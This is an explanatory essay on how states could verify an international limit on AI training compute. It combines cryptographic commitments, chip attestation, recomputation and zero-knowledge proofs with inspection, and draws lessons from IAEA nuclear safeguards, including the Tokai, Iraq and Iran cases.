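# Layered verification of AI agreements: combining cryptography, chip attestation and inspection

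## What must be verified, and why one method is not enough

Verifying an AI agreement means checking whether the parties develop and run AI systems within the agreed limits. Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that nobody on their territory may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. A program makes predictions over a very large body of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, to improve the predictions. The agreement does not limit inference, which is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Only an industrial-scale effort can exceed the training limit. A hundred thousand AI chips, the processors built for training and running models, would reach it in about 29 days if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

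States would count computation because they can find the hardware it runs on. Large-scale AI needs many chips in physical buildings, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Data and algorithms are harder to track because they are easy to copy and take up almost no space. Electricity use on that scale is detectable, but electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI activity.

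Each state is both a prover and a verifier. State A is the prover when it claims that its data centers keep to the limit, and the verifier when it checks the same claim by State B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. A company can also be a prover, and an international agency can be a verifier.

The verifier fears undetected cheating, because if A holds back and B secretly does not, A has weakened its position for nothing. The prover fears theft, because a rival who copies the model's weights gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Training data and code are nearly as sensitive, and a monitoring device from the other side might collect secrets or do damage. Baker and colleagues observe that in past arms control, avoiding leaks that endangered security was politically crucial. So A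 cannot simply hand its files to B's engineers.

When a state cheats openly, by expelling inspectors or switching off sensors, the problem is more one of enforcement than detection. The other parties can presume a violation from the refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and the agreement can define the refusal itself as a breach. Verification is aimed at a party that cheats in secret, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calls a "covert adversary", a term from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This party exploits any gap it finds and complies only if monitoring makes detection likely. An imperfect system can still work against it, provided that the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain from cheating.

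### Four claims to check

Declared compute is the computation that the prover reports. Undeclared compute is the computation it leaves out, on chips the verifier knows about or on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues build their framework on this distinction and split each half in two, which gives four subgoals:

- **1.A: the declared work is what the prover says it is.** If A reports a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations with certain code and data, that code and data must really have produced the model.
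- **1.B: the declared work has the required properties.** A may truthfully report a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations and hope that B fails to add up the total.
- **2.A: known data centers do no large undeclared work.** A may report one run and carry out a second on the same chips.
- **2.B: no hidden data centers exist.** This covers secret buildings, secret rooms in known buildings, and large collections of chips spread over many small sites.

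If all four claims hold, a large-scale violation, meaning one that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, is not possible. Smaller violations under two different subgoals could still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the agreement's level.

A cheater needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will choose the weakest. If nobody were looking for hidden sites, B could check A's reports three times and gain almost nothing. A sound design has to cover every subgoal before it adds a second check to any of them. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each meant to cover all four subgoals.

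Some rules require less verification. A cap on the number of chips a state may own requires only 2.B, since it does not matter what the chips do. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises requires only 1.A. The limit on training lies in between, because B does not need the details of A's inference but must check that work labelled "inference" is not training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly sets a separate goal of showing that known compute is not carrying out a large training run.

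In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task by where the chips are: monitored chips that evade the rules, new chips that never come under monitoring, and existing chips that are hidden. They sorted the policies in eight published proposals and found that these mostly address chips already under monitoring. But they expect the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable first, as violations require less computation.

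### The basic tools

Pilots exist, but no treaty verification system is in operation. The hardware firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a checking system around a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test bed of H100 servers for a government-funded team of attackers to break. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy.

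A *hash* function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. This makes a *commitment* possible. On Monday A writes "run 12 used 40,000 chips for nine days", adds a long random number so that B cannot find the sentence by hashing guesses, and sends B only the hash of the two together. On Friday B asks to see the record, so A hands over the sentence and the number, and B hashes them. If the result matches Monday's hash, B knows that A has not changed the sentence since then, but not whether it was true in the first place.

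A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Suppose a power meter signs the reading "412 kilowatts at 14:00". Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the meter's secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the reading since. The reading can still be wrong if someone has tampered with the meter or copied its key.

Commitments are far more useful when combined with a *random challenge*, a question that the prover cannot predict. Suppose A commits to a hundred segments of a training log, and B then picks one at random and asks to see it. If A forged ten of them, B has a one-in-ten chance of picking a forgery, and A can no longer repair the forged segments. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to inference. The operator commits to the intermediate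 values of the computation, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes, but it relies on sampling and on statistical properties of neural networks.

An *attestation* is a report that a chip signs with a key inside it, identifying the chip and the software it runs. B might receive "chip 7" with a hash of its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) and compare that hash with the one for the version both states approved. Chips could also certify that a model came from particular code and data, as Baker and colleagues outline. But anyone who extracts the key can forge any report. Experts disagree widely about whether such hardware could ever work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions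 of dollars to total impossibility.

In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. In the usual example, a color-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and the prover says whether he swapped them. A prover who sees the colors is always right, while one who is guessing has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The verifier ends up sure that the colors differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

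For an AI model, the statement might be "this answer came from the weights whose hash you hold". The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof takes. Baker and colleagues estimated that, as of early 2025, proving a piece of inference took about 500,000 times as much computation as running it, based on a proof that took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Anchuri and colleagues still put full proofs at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Some cryptographic proofs also reveal confidential information. The one in *Sable* (2026) shows that an output came from committed weights, but it exposes some of the values inside the computation. A company that used it to serve a closed model would in effect publish that model, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

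A more direct method, *recomputation*, repeats part of the declared work and compares the results. For example, A supplies its model's saved state at step 10,000, the code, and the data for the next hundred steps, and the rerun should reproduce the state A recorded for step 10,100. Because A's weights have to enter the machine that does the rerun, Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides guard. B provides and operates the hardware, and A controls what information leaves. Rounding differences give a cheater an innocent explanation for results that do not match, so *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* aims for reruns that agree to the last bit.

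A *seal* shows whether someone has opened a container. For example, B's inspector closes a server cabinet with a wire and photographs the scratches on the wire's fastening. If the scratches look different at the next visit, someone has opened the cabinet. An intact seal gives no evidence of what the servers computed between visits.

In an *inspection*, people enter the building, where they can check that it holds the 500 cabinets A declared, compare serial numbers, examine the seals and look for a room that is missing from the plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather.

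### Where each method stops

Each method of gathering evidence can serve as one layer of a system, and each has its own equipment and weaknesses. Besides the tools above, a verifier can take measurements from outside with power meters or with network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
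| Commitments and signatures | Nobody has altered a record since a given date; a known key signed it | Whether the record was true | Recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Recomputation of random samples | The declared code and data give the declared result | Work outside the declaration | Network taps, power meters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, without exposure of the secret data | Work outside the declaration | Network taps, power meters |
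| Chip attestation | Which chip is reporting and what software it runs | Chips that send no report; stolen keys | Inspection, outside measurement |
| Network taps | What data crossed the tapped cables | Whether the data match the declared work; computation that sends nothing across those cables | Recomputation, power meters |
| Power meters | How much electricity the machines drew | Which computation used it | Recomputation, network taps |
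| Seals, cameras and inspection | Which chips stand in a known building and whether anyone has moved or opened them | What the chips compute; unknown buildings | Attestation, taps and meters; chip tracking |
| Chip tracking, satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers | Where chips went; signs of a hidden site | What known chips compute; small, well-hidden sites | Inspection of suspect sites; the methods above at known sites |

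A check on declared work can succeed completely and still miss a violation in undeclared work. Suppose A has 200,000 known chips, which can supply 144 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A declares jobs that account for 74 million, and every sample that B recomputes comes out right. This gives B excellent evidence about the declared jobs but none about the other 70 million chip-hours, which are enough for one whole run of 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed earlier.

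Power meters can help reveal undeclared work, since idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones. But A can explain away the electricity used in a forbidden run by reporting inference that never took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the meter cannot be forged and that the declared work really ran, and it leaves the second assumption to other methods, such as recomputation. B therefore needs both methods, recomputation to show that the declared jobs are real and the meter to show that there are no others.

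Network taps make it harder for A to declare a fictitious job, because a real one should have left traffic on the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the taps' output as raw evidence, which later checks must compare with the declaration. A could respond by laying a cable around the tap or feeding some racks from a second power supply. These are physical acts, which seals, cameras and inspectors can help detect even though they cannot tell one computation from another.

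These methods work only at sites B knows about. To find others, B must track chips from the factory, search for sites from outside, and rely on people with inside knowledge. A hidden data center needs builders, technicians and engineers, and so does a plot to tamper with chips or sensors at a known one, so a single informant can expose a failure in any other layer. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting staff at its partner Microsoft. They also warn that informants may offer less protection as AI takes over engineering work and a violation needs fewer accomplices.

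## What nuclear safeguards teach about combining methods

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined methods of this kind since its first inspection in 1962. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This work is called safeguards. It involves about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026).

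### Accounting and its margin of error

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. A plant consists of one or more zones called material balance areas, and the operator measures the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator also measures everything inside the zone. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, as the difference between the stock in the books and the stock in the plant:

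MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a zone starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 650 kg. The books then show 550 kg. If the operator finds 547 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Inspectors compare the books with shipping papers and measure a sample of the containers.

For separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Powders and liquids almost never give exactly zero, because every measurement has an error and some of the material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA therefore has to decide how large a loss matters. Its unit is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It bases its deadlines for detecting a loss on how long a state would need to turn the material into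 weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

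The deadlines come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. They applied to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no hidden nuclear activity. The quantities and conversion times are the same in the 2022 edition, but the IAEA now plans its inspections state by state.

Accounting alone cannot meet these goals at a large plant. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1% at plants that separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any MUF below about 132 kg. If someone then took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. Only a loss of about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs, would give a 95% chance of an alarm.

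According to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), the physicist Marvin Miller published a similar calculation in 1990 for the large Japanese plant at Rokkasho and arrived at 246 kg. If the operator could measure the whole stock every month with the same 1% error, the uncertainty would fall to 6.7 kg and the reliably detectable loss to 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief taking 2 kg a month would stay well below the monthly detection threshold.

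This problem has also occurred in practice. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder built up inside the sealed work cabinets, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator's instruments could measure the trapped powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. The IAEA wanted the cabinets cut open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on new equipment and reported in 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and eight months passed before anyone noticed. Lyman credits the plant's accounting staff with the first warning, since several safety instruments had failed. Accounting can detect losses that other instruments miss, but in both cases it was far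 too slow to meet a one-month deadline.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

A thief who takes 8 kg of nuclear material may be able to hide the loss within the accounting error, but still has to move the material out of the building. The IAEA therefore adds *containment*, meaning walls and containers that show signs if anyone gets through them, and *surveillance*, meaning inspectors, cameras and other instruments that record movement. For example, a radiation detector at a doorway can register nuclear material passing through. This evidence does not depend on the precision of the stock measurements.

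Seals and cameras also save inspectors from measuring everything again. They might measure a canister in January and seal it. If the canister and seal are intact in December, inspectors can use January's figure for the closing stock without opening the canister. The same figure then appears in both the opening and closing stock, so any error in it cancels out. The seal preserves what the IAEA calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that nobody has moved, swapped or altered an item since inspectors last checked it.

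To confirm that a container has not been opened, inspectors have to examine the seal, its wire and the container itself, because a thief could leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the container. Some newer seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fiber and logs each opening, with cryptography protecting the log from forgery.

The IAEA's agreements with states also provide for combining the two kinds of evidence. One provision listed in *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) allows walls and other barriers to serve as the boundaries of accounting zones. Another directs inspectors to use seals and surveillance so that they can concentrate their measurements at a few key points.

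A broken seal does not prove theft, since a worker may have knocked it off by accident. A camera may have recorded nothing because someone switched off the lights. In either case, inspectors settle the matter through accounting, by measuring the material again. Seals and cameras in turn make up for the imprecision of accounting.

The IAEA normally uses *dual containment and surveillance* for material that is very hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a welded container. Two devices cover every plausible route for removing the material, and in the words of the 2001 glossary they "are not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". Two different types of seal would qualify, as would a seal and a camera. Two identical cameras would not, because darkness would disable both, and the IAEA counts the second only as a backup. Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues, in *Redundant and independent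 containment and surveillance systems*, studied how such pairs could reduce the need to remeasure very large or inaccessible stocks.

Many AI verification proposals have several layers, but by this standard, how the devices could fail matters more than how many there are. If two power meters run the same firmware, one flaw could compromise both, so the second serves mainly as a backup in case the first breaks. A power meter and a network tap are closer to independent checks, provided that no single supplier, key or technician could compromise both.

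### The failures in Iraq and Iran

Accounting, seals and cameras protect material that inspectors know about. Iraq's large secret nuclear weapons program was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of it was close to research sites under IAEA safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). A state could therefore keep correct accounts and intact seals while working on a bomb nearby. The IAEA had put most of its effort into known sites and little into searching for hidden ones (subgoal 2.B).

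In 1993 the IAEA began a program to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fitted within existing agreements, while others required new legal rights, which the agency set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including research, and opens more places to inspectors, who can take environmental samples there by wiping surfaces with ultraclean cloth. A laboratory then checks the samples for particles that reveal past work with nuclear material.

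Each state has to accept the protocol separately, so coverage is uneven. Hiroshima for Peace reports figures from the early 2020s showing that the IAEA could conclude for 72 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 60, its evaluation was unfinished. For 45 countries with no protocol in force, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards has conceded that even the protocol does not guarantee the discovery of every hidden site. The negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by including the right to look for undeclared sites in the original text.

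In Iran, the IAEA lost access to activities it had been monitoring. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began withholding recordings from some of the agency's cameras, including those at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built. Reinstalling the cameras would not show what Iran had made during the gap in monitoring. The agency would have to reconstruct past production from Iran's records and find a way to check whether they were genuine.

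The gap widened in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. As of 13 November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

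The IAEA also has not been able to verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since the bombing, as the Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The gap has lasted 17 months, while the 2001 glossary sets a deadline of one month for such material. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026, but it was the only facility in Iran they had seen in recent months.

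Iran told the agency that talks on inspections cannot proceed while the US president threatens further attacks. It also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that what inspectors learn must remain confidential. Whatever Iran's motives, detailed knowledge of a nuclear site would help anyone planning to bomb it. The same is true of a data center, so a prover may fear that inspection will expose it to attack as well as to the theft of its model.

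Better cameras or seals would not have solved this problem. The IAEA has told its member states that Iran is keeping its inspectors out, but it does not know what has happened to the uranium in the meantime.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers, while some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. If a state has declared 200,000 chips, inspectors should find 200,000, and they can seal the cabinets that hold them.

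Monitors could keep a similar balance for computation by subtracting idle chip-hours and those used in declared jobs from the total available. The remainder would be unaccounted for. In the earlier example, State A's chips supplied 144 million chip-hours a month, and a forbidden run needed about 69 million. If monitors could account for all use with a 1% error, the uncertainty would be 1.4 million chip-hours a month, about one forty-eighth of a run. Over a year it could add up to a quarter of a run, whereas the plutonium plant's annual error was ten times the amount that inspectors needed to detect. Accounting for chip-hours might therefore be easier than accounting for plutonium, but this assumes monitors could achieve a 1% error, which they might not.

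But past computation is harder to check than nuclear material. At Tokai, the operator could recover the missing powder and measure it. Once an operator has cleared a chip's memory, there is nothing left in it to measure, and inspectors can't detect last month's work by swiping the chip's surface, as they can detect traces of nuclear material. The trained model survives, but its owner can easily hide it.

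When a seal breaks, nuclear inspectors can usually measure the material again. An AI verifier that loses a month of records can recount the chips but cannot directly observe what they computed, and recomputation would cover only the jobs that the prover declared. An AI agreement would therefore need independent records, made and committed to while the work is running. Dual coverage, which the IAEA reserves mainly for material that is hard to remeasure, would have to be standard for computation.

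Software also changes much faster than nuclear material. A state needs three to twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon parts, which gives inspectors time to notice. An operator can load a different program onto a chip in seconds, so the main delay is the training run itself. With all 200,000 of its chips, A could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks. Annual inspections would be useless against this, and even monthly ones could easily miss it, so some monitoring has to continue between visits.

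Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg is the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries, but a limit of 10²⁶ operations could become too high much sooner if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

They also argue that AI is harder to inspect because it has many legitimate uses, whereas the nerve agent sarin has none. This argument works better against the chemical weapons analogy than the nuclear one, because enriched uranium also has civilian uses. But an instrument can tell reactor fuel at 4.5% enrichment from weapons material at 90%, and no comparable instrument exists for chips.

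### The IAEA as a model

The case for an international inspectorate rests partly on the history of arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed a database of 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties almost always inspected each other, and only about 5% of mechanisms used inspectors from an institution. In treaties with more parties, the share was 47%. Mutual inspections are difficult to coordinate among many states, and a state cannot dismiss a neutral body's findings as easily as a rival's. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often, which matters for a technology that needs monitoring between visits. These patterns reflect how negotiators wrote treaties and are not evidence that one type of inspectorate catches more violations.

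The IAEA has never had full access to the states that matter most for AI, which is a serious objection to using it as a model. In China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, safeguards apply only to selected facilities under voluntary agreements. Those agreements also allow the states to withdraw material from safeguards, according to the IAEA's conclusions in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A closer precedent for the United States and China would be the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

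Staffing would be another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They oppose adding AI to the IAEA's duties and propose a new organization that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This would remove one political obstacle, but the parties would still have to agree beforehand on which anomalies count and how many false alarms to tolerate.

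A deeper objection is that the comparison with arms control does not extend to countries' reasons for agreeing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls the comparison "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly may see no reason to accept limits, however good the inspectors are. Even governments that both want an agreement may disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley's example is the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections on the ground were necessary. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments, and the two sides never agreed on one. The treaty they signed later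 that year did not cover underground tests.

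## Verifying a limit on a training run from start to finish

Suppose State A declares that it will train a language model with 500 billion weights, using 40,000 of its 200,000 chips for 43 days. The training text is 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. The total is about 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit of 10²⁶. The chips work through the text in a million steps of 20 million tokens, each taking 3.75 seconds, and adjust all the weights slightly after each step.

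State B worries that A will continue the run for another 43 days, reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and report only half of them. B can calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training text, without a meter that counts operations, as long as it knows that A's description of the run is true and complete.

### Shavit's chain of evidence

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first full chain of checks for verifying a limit on a training run. The chain starts with each chip's firmware, which occasionally logs a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. Each chip holds only a piece of a large model, so a log entry identifies one piece at one moment. Once A produces weights that match the hash, B knows that those exact values were on that chip at that time, provided that the firmware is genuine and A cannot edit the log. Controls on who can sign and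 change the firmware have to ensure both conditions.

To explain the hashes, A keeps a training record, which Shavit calls a transcript. It contains the code and settings, the data, and saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If A saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the record has 1,000 segments, and the checkpoints alone take up about a petabyte. A commits to the record by sending B a hash of it, but the record could still describe training that never happened.

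Inspectors then choose chips at random and collect their logs. One in five of A's chips worked on the run, so a sample of a few dozen would almost certainly include some of them. A must match every hash in those logs to weights in a training record. If A trained for 86 days but recorded only 43, the later logs will contain hashes that match nothing in the record. A cannot credibly claim that the extra weeks were inference, because weights stay fixed during inference and these logs would show them changing.

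A match shows that the record contains the right weights, but A could have obtained them another way. Inspectors therefore pick segments at random and rerun them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for this and proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. One segment took A's 40,000 chips about an hour, or 42,000 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 42 hours to repeat it and could check five segments in nine days.

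These steps cover only chips that B knows about, so Shavit's design also tracks chips from the factory onward and keeps a directory of their owners, from which the inspectors draw their sample. The design exempts consumer hardware, so a cluster built from exempt chips would not appear in the directory.

If A is honest, every sampled hash appears in the record and the five segments reproduce the recorded results. The trusted cluster can then multiply out the total and report to B only that the run stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

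### Forged training records

If A had forged a tenth of the 1,000 segments, checking five at random would expose the forgery only 41% of the time. Checking 44 would raise the chance to 99% but would take the cluster 76 days. If A saved checkpoints ten times as often, the segments would be shorter and checking 44 would take about eight days, but the saved weights would take up ten petabytes.

If A secretly trains a model past the limit and splices it into an otherwise genuine record, only one segment needs to be false, and a sample of five segments has a 0.5% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, drawing on experiments that Choi and colleagues published in 2023. For example, the tests can check that the weights do not jump abruptly from one checkpoint to the next, and that each checkpoint shows signs that the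 model has memorized the data it saw most recently.

A could also choose its data so that training arrives at weights it already has. This attack requires carefully ordered data, so it fails if A must use a random order it did not choose. Random starting weights prevent A from beginning with a model it has already trained. The training code might also appear to calculate adjustments to the weights while actually copying finished weights out of the "training data". Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the structure of ordinary training, in which every change to the weights follows from the model's errors on a batch of data.

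These defenses have had only limited experimental tests, and nobody has proved that they stop every forgery. Shavit treated this as an open problem, a new variant of "proof of learning."

Even an honest rerun can differ slightly from the original, because chips that add numbers in a different order round them differently. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for customers who pay another company to train a model, accepts a rerun if it falls within a boundary set by experiment. The company is paid only if every sampled interval passes. A forger could exploit this tolerance, though. The customer also has to publish the initial model and the data, which neither state would do.

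### Proofs in place of a shared machine

The trusted cluster may be the hardest part of Shavit's design to negotiate, because A's weights and data have to enter it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design without one. A would repeat the sampled steps on its own chips and send B a zero-knowledge proof that they match the original run. The design covers dense pre-training, the long first stage of training for a model that uses all its weights on every token.

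Before the run, A writes a machine-readable description of one training step that specifies the model's layers, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers and the rule for choosing the next batch of data. A publishes a hash that covers this description, the starting weights and the dataset. For the weights and data, A uses a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This lets A later prove that a single item belongs to the set without showing the others. A also commits to a maximum number of operations.

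B then picks random examples from the committed dataset as a challenge. A trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the description.

During the 43 days, A's chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimates on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, so each step produces 756 hashes. A links the hashes in a chain so that it cannot add or remove steps later. Network taps also hash the traffic between machines. Without this outside record, A could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

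When the run ends, B signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals the random number that determines which steps it will check. B committed to this number before the run, so it cannot pick steps to suit itself. A repeats the chosen steps and feeds the results into a public checking program. The program confirms that the results match the earlier hashes, including those from the taps, and redoes the arithmetic for a random sample of entries. If it samples 4,605 entries from each table of numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the table is about 10⁻²⁰. B receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the weights, the data or the description.

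Sampling reduces the computation needed to prove a step roughly 100,000-fold, which is the main reason the estimate is so far below the 500,000-fold overhead that Baker and colleagues reported for older methods. Those methods also had to convert the model to exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips had performed.

Each proof includes a running count of operations. In the example, every step takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so A can exceed its total only by taking larger steps than described or more of them.

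| What A conceals | What exposes it | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| A wider model, with more weights in each layer | The weights do not fit the declared shape | One check of the starting weights |
| Extra layers | The recorded results do not lead to the final prediction, and the taps record too much traffic | One challenge |
| Twice the declared data | Half the steps use data from outside the committed set | Seven, for a 99% chance of detection |
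| Extra steps | The taps record more rounds of communication than A's chain has steps | A comparison of two numbers |

If A trained for 86 days, the taps would have recorded two million steps against the million in A's chain.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100 chips. For a run of that size with a budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add $2 million to $10 million. Most of that would pay for making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same bits. In their test of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, the fixed order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. The proofs would cost much less. Proving a full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000, and a program of about 10,600 challenges, most of them small, would cost $326,000. If B wanted to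 check only the limit on operations, $15,000 to $25,000 might be enough.

### What the proofs leave open

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips, but they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest problem involves backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. The proposed first target is a model with a million weights, 500,000 times smaller than the one in the example, and if that fails, the system would have to be redesigned. The taps also need work, because the software that moves data between chips has no stable public format to use when comparing the taps' hashes with A's.

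The starting weights leave a more basic gap. The opening proof shows that A began with the weights it had committed to, but not that those weights were random. A could secretly spend 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a model, commit to the result as its starting weights and then carry out the declared run. The counter would show 6 × 10²⁵ operations, half the true total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the origin of these weights to a later upgrade. The random starting weights from the work on forged records would close the gap if A had to generate them from a number that B supplied.

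Splicing is also still possible. If B checks 1,000 of a million steps, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a single false one. But a splice requires secret training, which needs chips, and B may be more likely to find those.

Hardware faults create the opposite risk, that an honest state fails. According to studies that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, chips corrupt a number without reporting an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A's run takes 42 million chip-hours, so it would contain roughly 400 to 4,000 such errors. A sample of 1,000 steps could easily include at least one that A cannot reproduce, which the protocol counts as a failure. If B allowed some failures, A could disguise deliberate changes as faults.

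Storing the weights from all million steps would take about a million terabytes, so A would have to keep occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them exactly.

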